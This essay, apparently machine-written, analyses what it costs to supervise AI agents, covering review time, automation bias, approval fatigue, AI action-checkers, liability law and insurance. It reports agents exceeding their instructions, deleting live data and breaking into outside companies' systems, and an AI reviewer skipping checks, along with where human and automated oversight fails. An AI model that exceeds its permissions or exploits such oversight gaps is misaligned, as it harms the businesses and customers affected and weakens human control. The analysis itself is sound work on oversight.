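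This is a large improvement in the kind of behaviour that makes autonomous agents risky, though it covers one type of cybersecurity task and OpenAI was testing its own model. Even a result of zero leaves some uncertainty, because an agent that stayed within its limits in every one of 100 trials could still exceed them in up to about 3% of cases.

OpenAI also tested agents that operate a computer, on tasks it had chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The rate of unwanted outcomes fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for Astra. The rate was 11.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. Because of how the tasks were chosen, these rates are probably much higher than a business would see in ordinary work.

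Success rates have improved too, but from a lower level. On AutomationBench, one of OpenAI's tests of professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so even an agent that stays within its limits can leave a lot of work for someone else to finish.

Checking an agent's work also prevents fewer failures when the agent behaves better. When OpenAI added an automatic reviewer to the computer tasks, the rate of unwanted outcomes fell from 22.0% to 4.3% for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for the newer one, Astra. Over 1,000 tasks, the reviewer would prevent about 177 unwanted outcomes with Sol and six with Astra. An automatic reviewer may be cheap enough to be worth using for those six, but paying a person to review all 1,000 tasks would be worthwhile only if the mistakes they prevented were very expensive.

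## What human review costs and what it catches

In the supplier-statement example, a reviewer needs 15 minutes to check work that takes 90 minutes to do, and catches 90% of the errors. The 15-minute assumption is slightly optimistic by the standards of other professional work. The 90% assumption can be far too optimistic, because people often approve bad work that they had ample opportunity to reject.

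### How long a review takes

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on assignments that experienced professionals had drawn from their own work in 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, it estimated how much time an expert would save by trying a model first. Experts reported that doing a task unaided took them 404 minutes on average. Judging a finished piece of work took 109 minutes, or 27% as long. At that ratio, checking a supplier's statement would take 24 minutes. An autonomous agent that gets 80% of statements right would then be cheaper than a supervised one if an undetected error cost less than about $150, up from $116.

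GPT-5 wrote a draft in about four and a half minutes, 90 times as fast as the expert, who took 404 minutes. In one of the paper's calculations, the expert spends 109 minutes reviewing the draft, then does the task from scratch if the draft isn't better than a human's. GPT-5's drafts were better 39% of the time, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working without GPT-5.

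| Model | Drafts better than the expert's | Speed gain without review | Speed gain with review and redoing | Cost saving with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.18× |

The expert would do better not to try GPT-4o first, because seven times out of eight they would review its draft and then do the task themselves.

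If the expert keeps asking GPT-5 for new drafts until one is good enough, the speed gain rises to 1.39. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, although METR found that GPT-5 often fails repeatedly on the same task. Patwardhan and colleagues think their method underestimates the gain, because an expert can improve the instructions after each failure and will review faster with practice.

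The standard for accepting a draft probably matters more. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts, they called about 29% bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable, though weaker than the human's work. If the expert redoes only the bad ones, about 18% of tasks need redoing and work speeds up by a factor of roughly 2.2. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, puts the gain between 1.12 and 3.56, with the upper figure applying only if rejected drafts take no time to fix. Even with a perfect model that wrote instantly, the gain could not exceed 3.7 unless review became faster.

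OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal version with longer assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the newest model scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor. On the original tasks, a gain of that size in the win rate would save the expert about 25 minutes of rework per task, but the review would still take 109 minutes.

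Skipping the review risks letting through catastrophic mistakes, such as wrong diagnoses or advice likely to cause physical harm. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, which is up to 1.8% of all tasks. At $86 a review, finding one such draft costs about $4,700, even if the reviewer never misses any. That is cheap for catching a wrong diagnosis but expensive for catching an insult to a customer, which the paper also counts as catastrophic. Patwardhan and colleagues leave the cost of such mistakes out of their estimates, and they assume that reviewers always judge correctly.

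### Why review may stay expensive

A GPT-5 draft cost about 76 cents and its review $86, so a free model would hardly have changed the bill. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu expect this imbalance to grow. Their model gives each task two costs:

Cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing × available knowledge)

Cost to verify = reviewer's wage × feedback delay ÷ reviewer's experience

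The cost to automate keeps falling because computing power and recorded knowledge keep growing. The cost to verify depends on people's experience, which takes years to build, and on the feedback delay, which is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good. A programmer learns within milliseconds that a program won't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad bet.

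A firm automates a task if an agent costs less than a person's wage, and it checks the result if checking costs less than it is willing to pay for safety. The paper's "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably.

A negative gap does not guarantee safety. Suppose a firm has 100 tasks, of which agents can affordably do 60 and people can affordably check 70, but only 40 are in both groups. The gap is minus 10 percentage points, but agents could be doing 20 tasks that nobody checks. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge this and say the risk comes from those unchecked tasks.

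The firm has reason to run them anyway, because it keeps the savings while its customers and others may bear part of the loss. Careful checking also produces tools and knowledge that rivals can use, so each firm is tempted to leave it to the others. The paper therefore predicts that firms will pay for expert review in fields such as healthcare and finance, where failures are expensive for them. Even there, it predicts, experts will check samples instead of everything.

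The weakest part of the model is that it counts feedback delay as a cost of checking. An error in a supplier's statement might not surface until the annual audit, but a reviewer with the delivery notes can find it in minutes. Catalini, Hui and Wu include the delay because the reviewer remains responsible until the outcome is known. That responsibility is a real cost, but it belongs with the loss from an undetected error. Including it in the cost of checking makes a lot of work with slow feedback look impossible to check. Their argument is stronger for business strategy, where a reviewer has no comparable records to consult.

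Another assumption in the model is that experience makes reviewers faster but not more accurate. In one version, wages rise faster than speed, so an expert's check costs more than a novice's. Taken literally, this means a shop should hire the least experienced reviewer it can find, though a real shop would also care how many errors that reviewer missed.

### Where future reviewers come from

Catalini, Hui and Wu also expect a shortage of people able to review, because agents take over the routine work through which juniors become experts. They call this danger the "missing junior loop". In their model, a profession's stock of experience grows with hours of hands-on work and deliberate practice, and loses a fixed fraction each year as people forget or retire, so in the long run it is proportional to the hours put in.

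The loss of skill would appear slowly. If agents take over 80% of the hands-on work and nobody adds practice to replace it, the stock of skill eventually falls by 80%. But if skill fades by 10% a year without practice, the stock falls by only about 8% in the first year and 40% after seven. An employer that judged the policy by its first year would see large savings and little loss of skill.

Experts who correct an agent's work may also be helping to replace themselves. When a lawyer fixes a contract that an agent drafted, the developer can use the correction as training data. The paper calls this the "codifier's curse", though clients may see it as a benefit if they later pay for fewer corrections.

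The paper cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI mainly replaced work instead of assisting with it. This fits the argument, but the study measured employment, not people's ability to review. The model also assumes that people learn nothing from reviewing. A junior who actually compares an agent's figures with the delivery notes probably learns something about suppliers' mistakes.

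Catalini, Hui and Wu's main remedy is simulated practice. A shop could do this cheaply by adding known errors to old statements and asking junior staff to find them. The shop would also learn what share of errors its reviewers catch, which few employers know.

### What reviewers miss

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

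A person tends to improve the result if they are better at the task than the AI, and to make it worse otherwise. Adding a reviewer who knows less than the agent can therefore be worse than having no reviewer. But in most of these experiments, people made a decision after seeing an AI's suggestion, which is more like approving a refund than supervising an hour of programming. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023 and measured average performance, while an employer may want a reviewer mainly to stop rare disasters.

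Automation bias explains some of the missed errors. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students without one, who had to rely on the instruments, missed 3% of the same events.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), radiologists rated breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

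Using AI can make people both faster and less accurate. Lijo reanalysed an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working alone took 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculated that using the AI was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time, and few wrong recommendations to a client can be corrected that quickly.

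In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued from evidence of this kind that people can't do what most of them ask. He thought the policies could make matters worse, because an agency can justify a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off its decisions, then blame that official when the algorithm fails. He proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. He was writing about government decisions, but a company can apply the same test to its own reviewers.

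### Approving and interrupting in practice

Programming agents provide the largest record of people supervising AI at work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's programming agent accepted 93% of requests for permission to act. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97% of requests.

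Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real programmer. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic replacement for these requests. But the artificial setting doesn't easily explain why people caught fewer commands as sessions went on.

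Fatigue makes review much more expensive for each dangerous request it stops. Suppose a programmer takes ten seconds to review each request, at a cost of 20 cents, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. At a 17% catch rate, the employer spends about $1,200 on review for each dangerous request stopped. If fatigue lowers the catch rate to 5%, that rises to $4,000.

Users of the same product can be much more critical. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of them may just prefer another approach. Still, users see a plan before the work starts, and it describes something they care about, while the fortieth request to run a command interrupts them in the middle of the work.

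Many users had already turned off much of the checking themselves. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that automatically approved certain commands, and most of those rules let the agent run almost any command.

In Anthropic's autonomy study, experienced users approved fewer actions and interrupted more often. This could reflect a change in how they supervise, harder projects that need more correction, or the product's default of asking for approvals until the user changes the setting. Nobody knows how many of the uninterrupted turns should have been interrupted, so the interruption rate can't show what share of errors users catch.

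In about 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Much of this supervision is guidance the agent needed to do the job at all, so an employer who counts only the final check will underestimate the cost of supervision.

People supervise complex work less closely than simple work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. The agent makes up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But an agent asks only when it notices that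 it is unsure, so it won't ask about a mistake it makes confidently, such as opening the wrong order.

Less intervention hasn't always meant worse results. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes, and the success rate relies on Claude's own judgment of which sessions succeeded.

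### AI checkers and machine-checked proofs

Anthropic's replacement for permission requests is a second AI model that checks each risky action before it runs. In August 2026 the company made this the default for individual and team subscribers. The checker blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, and its block rate stayed the same regardless of session length. It uses a small number of extra tokens per action. This kind of check has become much cheaper, contrary to what Catalini, Hui and Wu expect of verification in general.

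If the checker and the agent learned from similar data, they may share blind spots, so a firm could believe it had verified work when it hadn't. The paper represents this risk as a penalty, which it assumes is large but does not measure.

Anthropic's experiment shows that people can miss the same dangerous commands as an automatic checker. Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker let through, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone. Six is a small number to draw conclusions from, but this evidence suggests that a tired human adds very little to an automatic check.

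The checker did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not want it to overwrite the project's history. The user can judge that better than any checker, provided they read the agent's request for approval. Anthropic says the checker is no substitute for careful human review of important systems.

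AI reviewers can also check too little when they're told that errors are rare. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short briefs, each containing nine figures from companies' financial filings. He had put a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. When he told the reviewer the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Warning it that the 3% rate was unverified didn't help. The reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed an error, so the failure came from not looking, as it did for the students in the flying experiment.

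The reviewer's instructions put a price on each check, which gave it a reason to skip them. The experiment is also weak evidence about shared blind spots, because Lijo planted the errors himself. When a cheaper model wrote 140 briefs without planted errors, it made no mistakes. Having Sonnet review such drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and Sonnet found nothing to correct.

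Machine-checked proofs avoid the problem of blind spots in a different way. Catalini, Hui and Wu accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce. If an AI writes a proof in a formal language, a small conventional program can check every step, however strange the reasoning. A person then has to check only that the theorem matches what they meant to prove. This could cut review costs greatly for some software. For example, a proof could establish that a refund program never pays more than the price of the order, but not whether the item arrived damaged.

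### When review pays

Lijo's model of checking helps to explain which reviews are worth their cost. It treats a review as a search in which the chance of finding an error stays the same from one minute to the next. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, a reviewer who spends *V* minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking costs more than it is likely to save. With *L* for the loss from an undetected error and *w* for the cost of a repair, both in minutes, the cheapest policy leaves errors in this share of the work:

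κ/(*L* − *w*)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. The reviewer should check until errors remain in about 0.85% of cases. That takes about 12 minutes of checking per case if the agent is wrong 10% of the time, and less than one minute if it is wrong 1% of the time. A more accurate agent saves the reviewer time, but it doesn't reduce errors in the finished work until its own error rate drops below 0.85%.

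Making errors quicker to find improves the work itself. If the supplier agent puts each figure next to the matching line of the delivery note and this cuts the search from five minutes to one, the best policy lets through only 0.17%. Automatic tests already help programmers find errors quickly, but a lawyer checking an agent's legal argument may need almost as much time as it would take to write one.

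Human approval works best when employers require it for only a few well-chosen actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its platform were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the dangerous commands in the earlier example were all irreversible, a programmer could review only the irreversible actions, or eight in every 1,000. The approvals would cost $1.60 instead of $200, and one request in eight would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000. The programmer would have more reason to read each request and would be less likely to tire. One person could also serve many agents, as remote assistants do for driverless taxis. Limiting approvals in this way depends on software that can recognise an irreversible action before it happens. Anthropic's figure is an estimate that Claude made from individual actions seen out of context.

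Reviewers can check a sample of reversible actions after they happen. A wrong entry in a spreadsheet does little harm if someone finds it a few days later, but a payment to a fraudster may be unrecoverable within the hour, so the shop has to check payments before they go out or limit their size.

The reviewer also needs to know how often the agent is wrong. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes that a 10% error rate is 1% saves about 12 minutes per case but lets ten times as many errors through. Including the time spent dealing with those errors, the employer loses 33.5 minutes per case overall. A reviewer who expects ten times too many errors wastes only about seven minutes. An employer who is unsure of an agent's accuracy should therefore tell reviewers to expect more errors than it thinks likely, and correct the figure as the actual error rate becomes clearer.

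## Who pays when an agent causes harm

Most of the calculations so far assume that the organisation deploying the agent bears the full cost of every mistake. But the law, a contract or an insurance policy can shift part of that cost to a customer, a software supplier or an insurer, which gives the deployer less reason to pay for review.

### How liability enters the comparison

Suppose the deployer pays a share *s* of the loss *L* from an undetected error. As before, *w* is the cost of redoing a task, *r* the cost of a review, *p* the agent's success rate and *d* the share of errors the reviewer catches. The autonomous agent is now cheaper for the deployer when:

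*sL* < *w* + *r*/((1 − *p*)*d*)

For the agent that gets 98% of supplier statements right, human review saves the shop money only if an error costs the shop more than about $616. If an error costs $1,000 and the shop bears all of it, the shop keeps the reviewer. But the shop might bear only $300, while the other $700 falls on a supplier that can't pay its own bills because the shop paid it late. Dropping the review would then save the shop an average of $5.68 per statement and cost the supplier an extra $12.60.

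The law has two main ways to make a deployer pay for harm its agent causes. Under negligence, an injured person has to show that the deployer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the deployer pays even if it was careful.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how they treat the errors that a reviewer misses. If a court accepts review as reasonable care, the shop doesn't have to pay for those errors under a negligence rule. That makes review slightly more attractive and lowers the $616 threshold to $554. It also gives the shop a reason to buy the cheapest review a court will accept, whether or not the reviewer catches many errors. And a shop that doesn't pay for missed errors will ignore them when it chooses between a supervised agent and an employee with a narrow tool, whereas under strict liability it has to take them into account.

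Neither rule works well when a firm is too small to pay for the harm it causes. Take a start-up with $100,000 whose agent has a one-in-10,000 chance, on each task, of causing $5 million of damage. The expected harm is $500 per task, but the start-up can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10. A $20 review that prevents nine in ten of these accidents would reduce the expected harm by $450 per task. The start-up would refuse to buy it, because its own expected loss would fall by only $9. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive, provided the insurer charged more for unreviewed work.

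A deployer, such as an online shop, may also try to recover its loss from the company that supplied the agent. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) observes that providers often disclaim consequential damages, which are knock-on losses such as missed sales. This doesn't normally stop an injured customer from suing the shop. The shop therefore bears the loss and has good reason to review the agent's work, while the supplier, which could perhaps fix the fault for every customer at once, has less reason to do so. Some suppliers do accept particular risks, as Microsoft did in 2023 for intellectual-property claims against customers over its AI products, but that wouldn't help a shop whose agent had deleted its orders.

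### Laws that settle who pays

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot's answer was that travellers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after the trip. A page it linked to gave the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The tribunal made two C$10 slips in adding up the fares, so Moffatt got C$20 too little.)

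Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. The airline also cited its contract terms but never produced them, so the decision leaves open whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it. Business Law Today points out that the ruling isn't a court decision, which limits its weight.

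The chatbot gave information and left the traveller to act, so it was closer to a narrow tool than to an agent. Choosing a tool therefore doesn't by itself protect a business from liability, at least if the tool talks directly to customers. The decision also gives businesses only a weak reason to supervise. At C$20 an hour, C$812 buys about 2,400 one-minute checks, so checking every reply would pay only if more than one reply in 2,400 led to a successful claim of that size. Few customers would pursue an airline through months of emails and then a tribunal for a few hundred dollars. Correcting the chatbot's fare information would be far cheaper than reading all its replies.

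California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, which is the kind of argument the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It removes a legal advantage that autonomous agents might have had over supervised ones, but otherwise favours none of the three arrangements. It doesn't create strict liability, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or show that somebody else was partly at fault.

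Foreseeability could leave a large gap in liability. In its analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply ordinary ideas of blame to them. A shop that can't blame the agent may still argue that nobody could have expected what it did. That argument should get weaker as failures accumulate. After the Replit incident, a company that lets an agent delete live data will find it hard to call a deletion unforeseeable.

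The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes strict liability. A person harmed by a defective product has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The law-firm publication Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that the new rules cover suppliers of standalone software and AI systems, and extend liability along the whole supply chain. Under the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, they apply to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless they undergo a substantial modification or update. This exception could matter a great deal for agents, since suppliers often replace the underlying model.

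According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers damage to natural persons, so a company whose agent wipes its own records can't claim under it. The directive is also limited to harm such as injury or damaged property, so a customer wrongly denied a $60 refund would need to rely on another law. It mainly puts pressure on manufacturers. They can't count on every customer to review the product's work carefully, so they have more reason to limit what it can do and test it thoroughly. That favours narrow tools and tightly restricted agents.

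### Laws that call for a person

Other laws regulate the decision itself. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee and stop them, and requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. High-risk uses include choosing between job applicants and judging whether someone can repay a loan.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, partly because technical standards were late. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launched a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the oversight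 duty until it significantly changed the agent's design.

When the duty applies, it will favour supervision over full autonomy. It doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so a human-on-the-loop system may be enough. A company can't always avoid the duty by buying a narrow tool, because software that only ranks job applicants can also be high-risk.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Because the article applies only to fully automated decisions, it favours tools and supervised agents for work such as rejecting loan applications. It probably doesn't apply to minor matters such as a complaint about a cracked kettle.

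In late 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights campaign group, objected that the change would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026 the member states appeared to have dropped the change in a draft compromise, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

Colorado has chosen a cheaper form of review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. A person who gets an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis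 Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Reviewing decisions on request costs much less than approving each one in advance. If an agent decides 1,000 loan applications, rejects 300 and 30 of those applicants ask for a review, the lender pays for 30 reviews instead of 1,000. Of the laws discussed here, this one is the most favourable to autonomous agents in important decisions. But errors remain when applicants don't ask for a review, and the words "commercially reasonable" may let some lenders refuse one. The law also doesn't cover software that only summarises, drafts or routes information for a person, or customer-service triage, which is what the shop's classifier does.

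The Colorado law also limits how far companies can pass on the cost of discrimination. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended. A contract that makes one of them pay for the other's unlawful discrimination is generally void, although both can buy insurance. The penalties may be mild at first. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation where possible.

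### Whether a reviewer lowers liability

Xu and colleagues write that organisations keep human sign-off so that someone remains accountable when an agent makes a costly mistake. Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green made a similar argument about officials who sign off on government algorithms.

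Blaming the human reviewer for an agent's mistake may not save the company money. An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the reviewer may lose their job while the company still pays for the harm. Having a reviewer can otherwise help the company by supporting its claim to have taken reasonable care, or by keeping a decision from falling under the rules on automated decisions.

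The second benefit depends on where the company is. The law firm ZwillGen says that California's privacy rules exclude systems whose outputs get meaningful human review, while Colorado has no blanket exclusion. If a person examines every output alongside the information behind it and judges independently, a company in Colorado might still argue that its system doesn't materially influence the decision. But a review that thorough could cost almost as much as making the decision by hand.

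A token reviewer is less likely to help the company. Colorado's definition of meaningful review requires a trained person who has the authority to change the decision, looks at the primary evidence and doesn't default to the system's output. An employee who approves 40 applications in five minutes doesn't meet that standard, and the approval log, which the company may have kept to protect itself, would be evidence of that.

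By a rough estimate, a perfunctory review would have to protect the shop from a large share of its liability to be worth buying. In Anthropic's coding study, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the statement reviewer caught errors at that rate and an error cost $1,000, a $10 review of the 98% agent's work would raise the cost per statement from $24.00 to $31.44. The review would be worth buying only if it led courts to excuse the shop from about 43% of the remaining losses. A reviewer who caught 90% of the errors would lower the cost to $17.08, even if courts excused none of the losses.

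Some reviewers pay personally for an AI system's errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists, so these two weren't what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". That term fits someone who has a few seconds to judge an action and can't see what led to it. Employers can avoid putting reviewers in that position by giving them enough time, evidence and authority to reject the work, but these also make review expensive.

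### What insurers cover

Insurance pays little toward ordinary mistakes, because they usually cost less than the deductible, the part of each loss the customer pays. It matters more for rare disasters. Suppose the 98% agent's errors usually cost $500, but one error in a thousand costs $1 million. Without insurance, the autonomous agent costs about $34.00 per statement and the supervised agent $18.08, so the shop keeps the reviewer.

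Now the shop buys a policy with a $10,000 deductible. Leaving out the premium, the autonomous agent costs it $14.20 per statement and the supervised agent $16.10. If the premium is the same either way, the shop drops the review to save $1.90, and the insurer's expected payout rises from $1.98 to $19.80 per statement. If the insurer instead sets the premium to reflect this difference, the shop has a reason to keep the reviewer. Excluding AI losses from the policy has the same effect, but the shop must then pay for any disaster itself.

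Many businesses don't know whether their insurance covers AI risk. The Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, cites an estimate by the insurance broker Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes it. A business with silent cover may find out whether it is insured only after a loss, and possibly after a dispute.

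Some insurers may exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others for agents. AIG and Chubb are among the insurers that can use the existing exclusions. An AIG spokesman said the company adopts the standard forms automatically, so having the exclusions available doesn't mean it plans to use them. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and will recommend that its clients look for cover elsewhere if an insurer does so. Marsh represents insurance buyers, so it has an interest in broad cover.

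Cyber insurers, by contrast, have generally clarified how existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (August 2026). QBE, for example, covers a conventional cyber incident even if AI contributed to it. The insurers reviewed their policies after disclosures that agents under test had broken into outside companies' systems, including Hugging Face's.

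An agent can also cause a loss without a hack. Most cyber policies assume a security event, such as someone gaining access without permission. But if a company gives an agent access to its network to repair weak points, and the agent exploits one and exposes customers' data, there is no outside attacker and the agent had permission to be there. Some insurers may also refuse to treat an agent's expensive decision as a cyber event if the agent worked as designed. If the refund agent misread the shop's refund rules and overpaid 5,000 customers, the shop's cyber policy might well not apply.

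Specialist policies fill some of these gaps. Armilla AI, AXA XL and Munich Re sell cover for risks such as false outputs and models that perform worse than promised, with Munich Re offering limits of up to $50 million. That is ample for an online shop but small for a leading AI developer. The head of Testudo, another specialist insurer, told the Journal that the developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

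An AI supplier can also include insurance with its product. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a possible business in which a firm checks and insures agents' work before selling it. Its example is ElevenLabs, which launched an insured voice agent in February 2026. Including insurance would partly offset the harm done by disclaimers, because the supplier would gain directly from making fewer mistakes. The supplier can also monitor the agent as it works and adjust the price, which an outside insurer usually can't.

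### Why the risk is hard to price

Insurers rely on losses being mostly independent of each other. If 10,000 shops each have a small, independent chance of a fire, the total cost changes little from year to year. Agents' mistakes are less independent than shop fires, because many businesses use the same few models. A faulty update could cause thousands of refund agents to start making the same mistake on the same day, which would be very unlikely with thousands of separate employees.

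Xu and colleagues show why adding customers doesn't solve this. Let *q* be the chance of a shared failure in a given year. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss falls towards a fixed level:

*q*(1 − *q*) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)²

For example, suppose customers lose an average of $1,000 each in a normal year and $50,000 each in a year with a shared failure, which has a 2% chance. The expected loss is $1,980 per customer, but the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below $6,860, however many customers join. An insurer with 10,000 customers that charged only the expected loss would collect about $20 million a year and owe $500 million in a year with a shared failure. It therefore has to hold a lot of capital, buy reinsurance, limit its payouts or exclude shared failures, all of which make cover more expensive or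 less useful.

Insurers also have little experience to go on. According to Xu and colleagues, records of settled insurance claims for AI agents don't yet exist. If an agent causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks, an insurer would need to see roughly 25 disasters, or 250,000 tasks, to estimate that rate to within about a fifth. By then the supplier may have replaced the model, and the old record would be a poor guide to the new one. Fire insurers have less of this problem because buildings change more slowly.

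### When insured automation pays

Xu and colleagues proposed a way to price insurance for AI agents. They argue that the same model can be harmless in one business and ruinous in another, so an insurer should price each job based on the customer, the task and the agent's record of actions. An insured agent is worth using when its value to the customer is at least the sum of the expected claim, the cost of capital for large losses, and the costs of any controls and administration.

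Their software first sorts each action in the record into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or paying. It then scores the action for how widely it could do damage, how uncertain it is, when it happens, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. It multiplies the result by a score for irreversibility, so an action that only reads data adds no risk. From these scores it estimates the chance of a failure, and combines that with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to get an expected claim. The premium is:

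(1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × average claim in the worst 5% of cases

Here θ is an ordinary mark-up, and λ reflects how much it costs the insurer to hold capital against large losses.

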